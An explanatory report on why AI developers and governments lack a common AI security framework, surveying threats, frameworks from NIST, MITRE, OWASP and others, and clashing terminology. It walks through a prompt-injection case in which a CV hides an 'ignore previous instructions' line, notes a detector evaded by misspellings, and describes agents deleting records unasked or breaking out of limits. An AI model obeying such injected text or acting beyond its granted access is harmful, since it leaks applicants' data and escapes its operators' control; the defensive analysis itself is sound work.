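# Why AI developers and governments lack a common AI security framework, and what has been proposed

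## What is AI security, and who is responsible for it?

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their model weights from attack, and protecting other people from attacks carried out with or through AI systems. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. AI safety is a related field that deals with harm from an AI system's own failures or behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it. A hospital chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is a safety problem, and it is also a security problem if the error happened because an intruder altered the chatbot's reference data.

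Companies that train models share responsibility for AI security with the cloud companies that host the models, the businesses and agencies that use them, and governments. These groups have no common framework for this work. A framework in this field is any published scheme for organising security work, from a bare list of risks to a full set of management processes. Many frameworks exist, and they differ in their terms, requirements and procedures for reporting an attack.

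The meaning of "AI security" has broadened. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, describes an early field concerned mostly with inputs that fool a classifier and tampering with training data. Models then did narrow tasks such as recognising images or detecting fraud. Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, models have come to write code and work as agents, which are systems that take actions through browsers or other software, often over many steps. AI security now also includes protecting model weights, testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, and containing an agent that turns malicious. Some definitions are still narrower than this.

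### The main threats

Take a government agency that uses a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, to screen job applications.

One security risk for a recruitment agency that uses AI is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate needs no access to the agency's computers, because the model receives the agency's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and may follow the hidden line as though the agency had written it.

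Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker adds malicious material to the training data to change how the model behaves. Someone might plant web pages that pair an obscure phrase with glowing recommendations, hoping that a model trained on those pages will favour any CV containing the phrase. A developer will probably discover the poisoned data only after training, if at all, according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies. ETSI therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording the web address and the date of collection. If somebody later reports a poisoned page, the developer can use these records to check whether it was in the training data, though the records don't prevent poisoning.

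Theft of model weights harms the developer rather than the agency. An intruder or disloyal employee who copies the weights gets the product of what may be billions of dollars of research and can run the model without the developer's monitoring. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection against such theft from SL1 to SL5, based on how capable an attacker it should stop. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach SL3, which should stop moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and SL4 in two to three years. SL5, meant to withstand states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. These are expert estimates, and some of the co-authors work for firms that sell AI security services.

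A supply-chain attack compromises something the system depends on. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists model repositories, training infrastructure and software dependencies among the targets. The agency's contractor might download a doctored model that someone has substituted for the original in a free public repository. One defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release. Checking the hash would reveal the swap, but not a flaw that was in the model before the developer computed the hash.

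Finally, an agent may act outside its limits. Suppose the agency lets its screening tool send email, book interviews and update personnel records. If told to clear a backlog, the tool might delete applications nobody meant it to touch, even with no attacker involved. A hidden line in one CV might also make it email the other candidates' files to a stranger, so that prompt injection leads to a data breach. David C relays a rule that an LLM's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes information from that party. An assistant reading a stranger's CV would then have no more access to personnel records than the stranger has.

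### How AI differs from ordinary software

A security flaw in ordinary software usually sits in particular lines of code that programmers wrote. The maker corrects those lines, tests the result and sends customers a patch. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, so a flaw in the model often has no particular line to correct. The software around the model can still be fixed line by line, and much of AI security is familiar work there, such as restricting access and keeping logs.

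SQL injection, the older flaw in David C's title, shows the difference. SQL is the language many programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into the name field of a web form, for example, and a badly written site runs it. A "parameterised query" prevents this by specifying in advance which part is the command and which part is data, so the database never runs anything typed into the name field. An LLM has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to their own instructions or by marking outside text as data. Filtering out known bad phrases helps less, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

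David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. This conclusion is based on how current LLMs work and might not apply to a different kind of model. Either way, the practical advice is to use ordinary, predictable software outside the model to limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds, and to consider not using an LLM where an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

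Randomness also makes testing harder. Most LLM products choose each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so an attack that fails once may succeed when the same text is sent again. Security teams therefore measure how often an attack works. Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attack that works once in a hundred tries is still useful to someone who can try a thousand times.

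In its baseline, ETSI calls on developers to supply security patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests, because retraining a model to remove one weakness can change its behaviour in other ways.

### Who is responsible for what

A developer trains a model or makes it available to others. A deployer uses the model in its own product or operations; ETSI calls roughly this role a "system operator". ETSI also defines a "data custodian", who controls permissions for the data and is responsible for its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles at once. If the agency adapts the model using its own past hiring decisions, it becomes a developer under ETSI's definitions, remains a system operator, and is probably a data custodian too.

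ETSI divides the duties roughly by who can carry them out. Developers test a model before release and tell deployers about any threats the developers cannot resolve. Deployers test again before putting the system into use, keep logs, and pass warnings on to users. Both need a plan for handling incidents. Much of this depends on developers sharing information with deployers, who cannot inspect the training data of a model they rent.

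The cloud host owns the computers that run the model and often controls the physical security, the network and some of the logs. ETSI's list of roles has no separate entry for it. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers and deployers make sure their cloud contracts support compliance. In practice, the contract may determine what the host must do for the agency after a break-in.

Governments have several roles in AI security. They deploy AI systems they buy, so they need the same information from suppliers as any other deployer. They also regulate, as the European Union does by setting legal duties in its AI Act. Finally, they help to defend others. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has published a playbook on how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share information about incidents. In July 2026 the White House announced a group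 in which AI developers and providers of essential services will share vulnerabilities found by advanced AI and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

Governments also hold classified intelligence about who is attacking and how. Gekker and colleagues point out that AI companies face attacks by foreign states but have only limited access to that intelligence. The companies, however, know their own systems far better than any agency does. The government's roles as defender and regulator can conflict, because a developer may hesitate to report a break-in to the agencies that help defend it if regulators might hear of it.

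### From taxonomy to law

The documents that govern this work do different jobs, and prompt injection can serve to tell them apart.

A taxonomy is an ordered list of threats, techniques or harms, each named and defined. Cisco's, for example, lists "direct prompt injection" under the attacker's aim of hijacking the system's goal. A taxonomy lets two teams tell that they are discussing the same attack, but it does not require either to act. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk, such as blocking the agency's screening tool from email while it reads CVs.

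A baseline is a minimum set of security requirements that every system in scope must meet. Under ETSI's baseline, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone must have assessed the risk of granting them. This requirement leaves room for judgement, so two agencies could both meet it while giving the same tool quite different access.

A standard is a document that a recognised body adopts through a formal procedure, so that many organisations can work from one text. Following a standard is normally voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. ETSI's document is both a baseline and a standard. It became a European Standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. It separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

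Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent assessor, that a product or organisation meets a standard. It means a buyer doesn't have to repeat the assessment, but its value depends on the quality of the tests and on which version of the system the assessor examined. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity with its baseline. A law creates duties that a public authority can enforce. Laws often state the aim and leave the technical detail to standards.

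### What ordinary cybersecurity already shares

If criminals break into a hospital through a flaw in its remote-access software, the hospital, the software maker and the government can all refer to that flaw by the same number. They can look up a severity score that anyone can recompute, describe the intruders' methods in terms other defenders know, and warn other hospitals through an existing body. These are separate systems that took decades to build.

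The number comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), software flaws had no common naming system in 1999, and comparing the output of two vendors' security tools took a lot of work. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, began giving each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier made up of the year and a serial number. There were 321 records in the first year. MITRE assigned nearly all the numbers itself until there were too many for it to handle. In October 2016 the programme required its partner organisations, many of them software makers, to publish records for flaws in their own products. By September 2024 there were 408 such partners in 40 countries, and the volunteers among them produced 84% of that year's records.

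CVE still has weak points. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the US government has always been its only funder, while the European Union's own vulnerability database builds on CVE numbers. US funding nearly lapsed in 2025. A newer problem is the growing number of entries. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, up from 28,961 in 2023. AI-assisted searching for flaws accounts for much of the increase. CISA has proposed changes to the programme's governance, data systems and record quality.

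Because a CVE number does not show how severe a flaw is, security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. In current versions, 9.0 and above counts as critical. FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns the specification. The score measures severity, not risk, as the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics*. NVD scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw, so the organisation that runs the affected machines has to adjust for how they are used. For example, a critical flaw on an isolated test machine may matter less than a medium one on a public website.

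MITRE ATT&CK catalogues how attackers get into a network, move through it, and take data out. An investigator who describes an attack in ATT&CK's terms gives other defenders a list of techniques to look for in their own logs. MITRE updates the catalogue as attackers change their methods. Version 20, released in October 2026, added techniques that target or use AI, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

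The warning to other hospitals would go through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), whose members, all from one sector, exchange threat and incident information. American industries began forming ISACs in the late 1990s. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, and the information technology sector's centre took up the proposal in IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In February 2026 the AI centre was still under discussion, and a senior CISA official could not say when it would be completed, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

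## Which AI security frameworks exist, and where do they overlap or leave gaps?

Organisations can choose from dozens of published frameworks for securing AI systems. The best known come from NIST, the US government's standards agency, from technology companies, and from non-profits such as MITRE and OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers. OWASP has matched 51 vulnerabilities to entries in 25 frameworks.

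All of these are voluntary, including NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI priorities to an existing cybersecurity framework. But *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may come to judge an organisation's cybersecurity against the profile.

### Managing risk and naming attacks

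NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. It is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, and it divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies and assigning responsibility, "map" covers identifying where the organisation uses an AI system and what could go wrong there, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers acting on the results.

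If an agency uses a language model to screen CVs, mapping would show that strangers write the text the model reads. Measuring would mean sending the model CVs with hidden instructions and counting how often the model follows them. The framework doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate or specify which control to use if the rate is too high. It also covers much more than security. "Secure and resilient" is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include fairness, privacy and transparency.

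NIST supplements the framework with "profiles", which apply it to one technology or sector. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0, which keeps the four functions but renames the framework the SI Risk Management Framework, where SI stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term in place of AI, though some still say AI. "SI system" in a recent NIST document means the same as "AI system" in an older one.

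A separate NIST document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), sets out a draft taxonomy of attacks, with countermeasures and a glossary. Its five authors work at NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning they target, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV attacks a system already in use, and the attacker controls a document the system will read. A web page planted to poison training data attacks the same model months earlier, and the attacker may know nothing about the agency.

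NIST's new draft edition concentrates on attacks against agents. It indexes these attacks separately so that other documents can refer to individual entries (NIST, 2026). NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, so the March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

MITRE's ATLAS applies the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' methods, to attacks on AI. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each step, such as gaining access or taking data out. It also lists countermeasures and case studies of real attacks and research exercises. A security team could use it to write up the CV attack as a sequence: the attacker composes the hidden line, submits the CV, gets the model to follow the line, and uses the tool's email access to send files out. The team can then check whether its logs would record each step. NIST's taxonomy is better suited to people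 who write standards or study a whole class of attacks.

OWASP's Top 10 lists are much shorter and are written for programmers. The 2025 list for LLM applications puts prompt injection first. It also includes leaks of sensitive information, data poisoning and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more access or freedom than its job needs. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with attackers taking over an agent's goal. A team can quickly turn ten entries into a test plan, but the lists leave out lower-ranked risks.

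OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a more detailed guide, free and 383 pages long, that volunteers keep revising. It groups threats and controls by whether an attack comes through the input, during development, or by conventional means against the running system. It also has chapters on testing and privacy. OWASP says the Exchange shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. It also says it works with NIST, MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI, among others.

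### Controls and company frameworks

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, comes closer to giving instructions. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover 18 domains, from audit to the management of staff laptops and phones. One control calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and another for a plan to correct whatever the auditors find, with progress reports to the people concerned. An auditor can check whether a company has done these things, which is hard to do with the broad functions of the AI RMF.

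The matrix also assigns work by role. A "model provider" trains or distributes models, and separate roles cover companies that offer applications and those that run the services connecting models to them. In the audit domain, however, the guidance for model providers mostly repeats the guidance for all roles. A model provider and an application provider would get nearly the same advice on independent assessments, although they hold very different evidence.

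The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Intel, and operates under OASIS Open, a standards consortium. Sponsors pay for its services, and any developer can join the technical work for free, according to CoSAI's *Making AI Systems Secure for All*. CoSAI's risk map links each risk to the part of an AI system where it arises, the controls that reduce it, and the party that should apply them.

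Much of that map came from Google. The company published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 as six principles, such as extending existing security measures to AI and including AI in threat monitoring. It later added a map of 15 risks, among them prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and "rogue actions" by agents. In October 2025 Google extended SAIF to cover agents more fully and donated the map's data to CoSAI, which is why the two maps resemble each other.

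Google also has a Frontier Safety Framework, which ties the protection of model weights to what a model can do. A model that could give serious help with cyberattacks, for example, should get stronger protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar policies. Each company writes its own thresholds and decides for itself when a model has reached one.

| Framework | Author | Contents | Main readers | Version or date |
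|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | NIST | Four functions for managing AI risks of all kinds | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | 1.0, January 2023; draft 2.0, December 2026 |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Hamin and colleagues, for NIST | Attack types, countermeasures, glossary | Standards writers, developers, evaluators | Draft, November 2026 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Attack techniques by step, with case studies | Security teams | Continually revised |
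| Top 10 lists | OWASP | Ten risks for LLM applications and ten for agents | Programmers | 2025 edition; December 2025 |
| AI Exchange | OWASP | Threats and matching controls | Developers and security staff | Continually revised |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Controls in 18 domains, by provider role | AI providers and auditors | 1.1, June 2026 |
| Risk map | CoSAI | Risks linked to system parts, controls and roles | Developers and deployers | Google data added from October 2025 |
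| SAIF | Google | Six principles and a map of 15 risks | Developers and deployers | June 2023; extended October 2025 |

### How much the frameworks have in common

Having many frameworks is a problem only if they disagree or leave things out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, compared AI governance frameworks to look for common ground, as Mitchell (2025) reported in *Tech group provides 'crosswalk analysis' of AI governance frameworks*.

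West, Hubbard and Friedman examined two kinds of document for the Center. The operational ones were the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation) and AI Verify (a testing framework from Singapore). The broader policy documents were the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in 2023; White House orders and other administration actions on AI; and the "Secure by Design" principles for software makers. They compared the frameworks under each of the AI RMF's four functions and found "significant commonalities" in how the frameworks approach risks and advise on reducing them. They considered the documents complementary, since some deal with ethics and others with risk management, testing or certification.

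This is good evidence that governments and standards bodies agree on how to organise the work. It is weaker evidence about security, because the comparison leaves out ATLAS and the OWASP lists, which contain much of the detail on attacks. The headings are also broad enough to fit almost any management document. Two frameworks can both include testing under "measure" when one covers checks for biased results and the other covers attacks on the model. West and her co-authors recommend more work on "emerging gaps" in both advanced and everyday AI.

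NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* include tables that match entries in the AI RMF to those in AI Verify, OECD principles, and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. In the table for ISO/IEC 23894, the AI RMF's "govern" function corresponds to ten clauses and sub-clauses, including those on leadership, the assignment of roles and the allocation of resources. One of the ten, the clause on design, also appears under "map".

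A company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 can use the table to find documents it could reuse for the AI RMF. It would still have to read both texts to check whether those documents are sufficient, because a match means that two passages cover the same subject, and one may be much more demanding than the other.

### Governance frameworks as security guides

Frameworks that agree with each other can still leave a system insecure if they are all vague on the same points. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audits three governance documents that, it argues, many organisations use as security guides: the AI RMF, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

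Five researchers read the documents line by line, working independently at first. They logged every "security concern", which they defined as a recommendation or policy that could weaken security if carried out as written. They then measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Their scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, which is high.

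The final list had 136 concerns, many of them about loose wording. For instance, the ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how data flows through their systems but doesn't require it. It also asks for "appropriate" technical measures against bias without defining the term.

The researchers rated each concern's likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then combined the two into a risk score. To compare causes, they calculated each cause's share of a framework's total risk points. In ALTAI, for example, under-defined processes scored 0.33, meaning they accounted for about a third of the points.

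The headline results come from another measure, the "compliance-security gap percentage". The paper reports 69.23% for the AI RMF and 80% for the ICO toolkit, and describes these as shares of risks that the frameworks leave unaddressed. The definition of the measure doesn't support that description:

gap percentage = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns found × 100

The result measures how serious the researchers judged the flaws they found to be, so a document whose only flaw was serious would score 100%. Nobody started with a list of real threats and checked each framework against it, so the result doesn't measure what share of those threats a framework misses.

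The figures also don't match the paper's own counts. Its results table lists 30 concerns for the ICO toolkit, of which 19 (63%) are high or extremely high, and 28 for the AI RMF, of which 17 (61%) are. The later discussion of ALTAI attributes the AI RMF's breakdown of 28 concerns to ALTAI, but the table lists 78 for ALTAI. Until these discrepancies are corrected, the percentages can't support a ranking of the frameworks.

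The audit's wording examples are more useful than its scores. Four industry experts reviewed a sample of the concerns, chosen mainly from the most serious, and the researchers kept a concern only if at least three of them supported it. The experts changed some of the conclusions. For example, the researchers had judged the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, but after talking to the experts they accepted that an organisation could document the consultation.

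Some of the paper's evidence has little to do with security. It illustrates the danger of under-defined processes in ALTAI with the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020, which caused an outcry over fairness but involved no attacker. The researchers acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were meant to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI. They also studied each document in isolation, whereas an organisation might use a governance framework for its policies and OWASP or ATLAS for attacks. The audit still gives good reason not to rely on any of these three documents alone.

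### Problems that developers report

Frameworks can also leave out problems that people run into every day. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, looked for such problems in discussions on Hugging Face, where people share AI models, and GitHub, where they share code. They collected about 2.2 million posts from connected projects on the two sites. Only about 1% contained obvious security terms such as "vulnerability", so a keyword search would have missed most of the posts about security problems.

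They therefore labelled several hundred posts by hand and trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to recognise the rest. It flagged 312,868 posts, about 14% of the collection. When they checked a random sample of these by hand, about 13% turned out not to concern security. They discarded those, analysed 753 of the remaining posts in detail, and sorted what they found into 32 types of problem and 24 types of solution.

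| Area | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Problems with models and data, the parts that set AI apart from other software, made up about 16% of the mentions. Most of the rest would be familiar to any security team. In one case, users of an image-generation program copied a network setting without understanding it and exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet.

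Nguyen and colleagues argue that OWASP, Cisco and AVID (another public taxonomy of AI flaws) overlook many common problems because they draw mainly on academic and white papers. One of their two main examples is incompatibility between software components, the most frequent problem, which came up in about a third of the posts. The other is unsafe loading of pickle files, which appeared 85 times. Python programs use these files to save data, including models, and loading one can run code hidden inside it.

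Whether the first example is a security problem depends on how security is defined. Nguyen and colleagues include accidental conditions that make a system unavailable, such as a crash caused by an unsupported file type. Many security teams would call that a reliability problem and pass it to another team. If security requires an attacker, OWASP had good reason to leave most of these cases out.

The pickle example is stronger, though "overlook" overstates the gap. OWASP's 2025 list mentions malicious pickle files in its entry on data and model poisoning, but a programmer who reads only the ten headings would miss it.

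How often people discuss a problem is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Developers ask about failed installations on public forums, but an AI company is unlikely to report the theft of its model weights there. The study covers only open-source projects, as Nguyen and colleagues note, so it can't show what goes wrong inside the companies with the most capable models.

Their figures show a more serious shortage of solutions. Developers mentioned 39 for models and data, compared with 658 for software and external tools. OWASP recommends vetting models and data before use, but developers often can't do this because they can't tell what a model has learned or what was in its training data. Many use workarounds instead, such as changing the format of the prompt. Specialist tools also have flaws, and users reported that they could get past one prompt-injection detector by misspelling words.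 The frameworks cover these threats, but nobody may know how to carry out some of the advice in them.

Only 320 of the 312,868 posts, about 0.1%, had a link to a CVE number. Many posts don't need their own number because they describe crashes, bad settings or a flaw that other posts also describe. Still, the low share shows how much practical knowledge about AI security sits in discussion threads that other defenders may never search.

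### Overlap, conflict and gaps

Most of the duplication among the frameworks is harmless. Prompt injection appears in NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, OWASP's list for LLM applications, Google's map and Cisco's taxonomy. The agency with the CV-screening tool loses some time if its supplier and staff use different ones, but a competent engineer can tell that both describe the same attack. The documents also often refer readers to each other. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to draw on the AI RMF and OWASP's LLM list when they write their audit policies.

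Different minimum requirements can also coexist. The Alliance asks for an independent assessment every year, and ETSI recommends new security tests after a major update. The agency can do both, but it pays for the extra work, and it pays more if two auditors want the same evidence in different forms.

A conflict is more serious, because following one document makes it harder to follow another. None of the three studies searched for conflicts systematically, so they don't show that conflicts are rare. Logs are one likely source of conflict. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, calls for organisations to collect and retain evidence of what an agent did. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they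 need it. The log of an agent that reads CVs, for example, contains a lot of personal data. An organisation subject to the European law can follow both if it sets a sensible retention period, but it has to decide for itself what is sensible.

Documents can also define incidents differently. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If the screening tool deletes applications of its own accord, that could be a control incident. Emailing files to a stranger because of a hidden line in a CV would not count, since an attacker gave the instruction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes both attacks and unintended actions under "SI incidents". Each definition makes sense for its purpose, but a developer and an agency that use different definitions will count different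 numbers of incidents.

Some matters had no agreed guidance until recently, and others still have none. Most older guidance on incidents is written for systems already in use. The October document is an early attempt to address agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. It offers ten voluntary practices, from building technical controls beforehand to notifying the government afterwards.

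It remains unclear who should do what after an incident. A developer and a deployer can each have the incident plan that ETSI requires and still assume that the other will preserve the logs. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed incident management at NIST's workshop in May 2026. The resulting report lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need work.

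There is also no agreed scale for rating how dangerous a model is and how much protection it needs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American political proposal, criticizes this gap and contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, where each hazard category has its own required safeguards. RAND's security levels grade protection but don't specify which models need SL3 and which need SL5, so for now each developer decides under its own policy.

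## Why do developers and governments mean different things by the same words?

The vocabulary of AI security comes from several professions. Engineers who assess cars and industrial plants had a meaning for "safety" long before chatbots existed, and computer security staff had their own meanings for "vulnerability" and "incident". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) recounts that, from the mid-2000s, researchers who worried that machines might surpass people used "AI safety" for the problem of keeping such machines beneficial. Governments added the language of national security. When a contract or law uses one of these words without defining it, a supplier can do what it thinks the text requires and still not do what the agency wanted.

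### Security and safety

Gekker and colleagues separate two main senses of "AI security": protecting AI systems from cyber threats, and what advanced AI means for national security. An official responsible for the first spends the budget on access restrictions, logging and guarding model weights. If responsible for the second, the same official might pay for tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a model with perfectly guarded weights could still fail those tests.

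Many users of the term fall between the two. Gekker and colleagues' definition goes beyond protecting AI systems but leaves out most of national security strategy. ETSI's *TC SAI* describes a committee with a wider scope, which covers AI as the thing to defend, as a source of threats and as a tool for defenders, along with "societal" security and safety. Chang and colleagues at Cisco add accountability, meaning that people can audit and control what an agent does with the permissions they gave it. A buyer who adopts Cisco's definition would ask for records of who authorised each agent, but one who adopts Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security as resilience against intentional attacks might not.

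Researchers distinguish security from safety in different ways. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety work stops a system from harming its surroundings, and security work stops the surroundings, often an attacker, from harming the system. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks.

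They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the text has changed. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. A defence that works well against accidents can be useless against an opponent, which is a good reason to keep the two ideas separate.

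The two tests give different results for misuse. Suppose a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware. The system is causing harm to the world outside it, so by Khlaaf's test this is a safety problem. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues quote, also includes the use of AI "for nefarious purposes" under safety. Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem if the criminal tricked the model into ignoring its filters. If the model had no filters, neither of their formal definitions would fit, because the criminal intended the harm but didn't attack the system. A developer that divides its staff by those definitions has to decide separately who handles such requests.

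Some developers also use "safety" to mean that a model behaves as people want it to. Cisco's definition, for example, includes alignment with human values. Khlaaf objects that engineers call this a system requirement, a statement of what the product should do, and that a product can meet its requirements and still hurt people. A self-driving car may have a requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross the lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The distinction affects what evidence an agency should accept. Proof that a CV-screening model follows its instructions is weak evidence of safety if the instructions would treat some applicants unfairly.

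### Risk and vulnerability

Khlaaf complains that AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In security, a threat is an undesirable event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. By these definitions, many of the "risks" in OWASP's lists and Google's map are threats, because a heading such as "prompt injection" comes without an estimate of likelihood or severity for a particular system.

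In Khlaaf's example of a fuller entry, the hazard is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. Its severity is "critical" and its likelihood is "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An agency could set a limit on these ratings in advance and refuse to deploy a system that exceeds it, which it couldn't do with only a list of threats, even one the supplier calls a "risk assessment".

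ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an assessment depends heavily on whose objectives the assessor has in mind. An agency that mainly wants to fill posts quickly might rate a leak of applicants' data as a minor risk, whereas Khlaaf's definition starts with harm to health, assets or the environment.

Definitions of "vulnerability" differ on whether there has to be an attacker. Lin and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness that an adversary can exploit, while NIST's longstanding cybersecurity definition also includes weaknesses that could be triggered by accident. If a screening agent sometimes deletes applications while clearing a backlog, the weakness behind the deletions is a vulnerability under NIST's definition, but under Lin and colleagues' definition it is a vulnerability only if somebody can cause the deletions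 on purpose. The choice of definition may decide whether the developer's security team takes a report of the problem, warns other customers and sets a deadline for a fix, or whether the report joins a queue of ordinary bugs.

Whether a flaw counts as a safety or a security problem can also change over time. Lin and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit a safety flaw, such as a predictable bias, once they know about it. A team that closed a report of the flaw as a bug may then have to reopen it as a vulnerability.

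### Red-teaming and control

In cybersecurity, a red team imitates an attacker to test an organisation's defences. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used "AI red-teaming" for structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs. Cisco offers its taxonomy, which covers both technical attacks and 25 categories of harmful content, as a basis for red-team exercises. Gekker and colleagues want specifications for red-teaming that matches the abilities of particular adversaries and covers the infrastructure around the model.

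Suppose a government agency's tender says only that the supplier must red-team its model. The supplier could spend a week sending the model hostile prompts and report the results honestly. The agency might assume that somebody had also tried to break into the servers and steal the weights. The two exercises need different staff and cost different amounts, and passing one is little evidence about the other.

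Auditors use "control" to mean a specific measure, as the Cloud Security Alliance does in its AI Controls Matrix. Gekker and colleagues note that AI researchers also use it to mean either the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the full range of human abilities. The "control incidents" that NIST, NSA and CISA describe are closer to the researchers' usage.

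A security manager who hears that "a control failed" will look for the broken security measure and repair it. If the speaker meant that the agent was acting on its own, repairing an access rule may not change its behaviour, and the manager may need to stop the agent first.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the most widely borrowed definition of an AI incident. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

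- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

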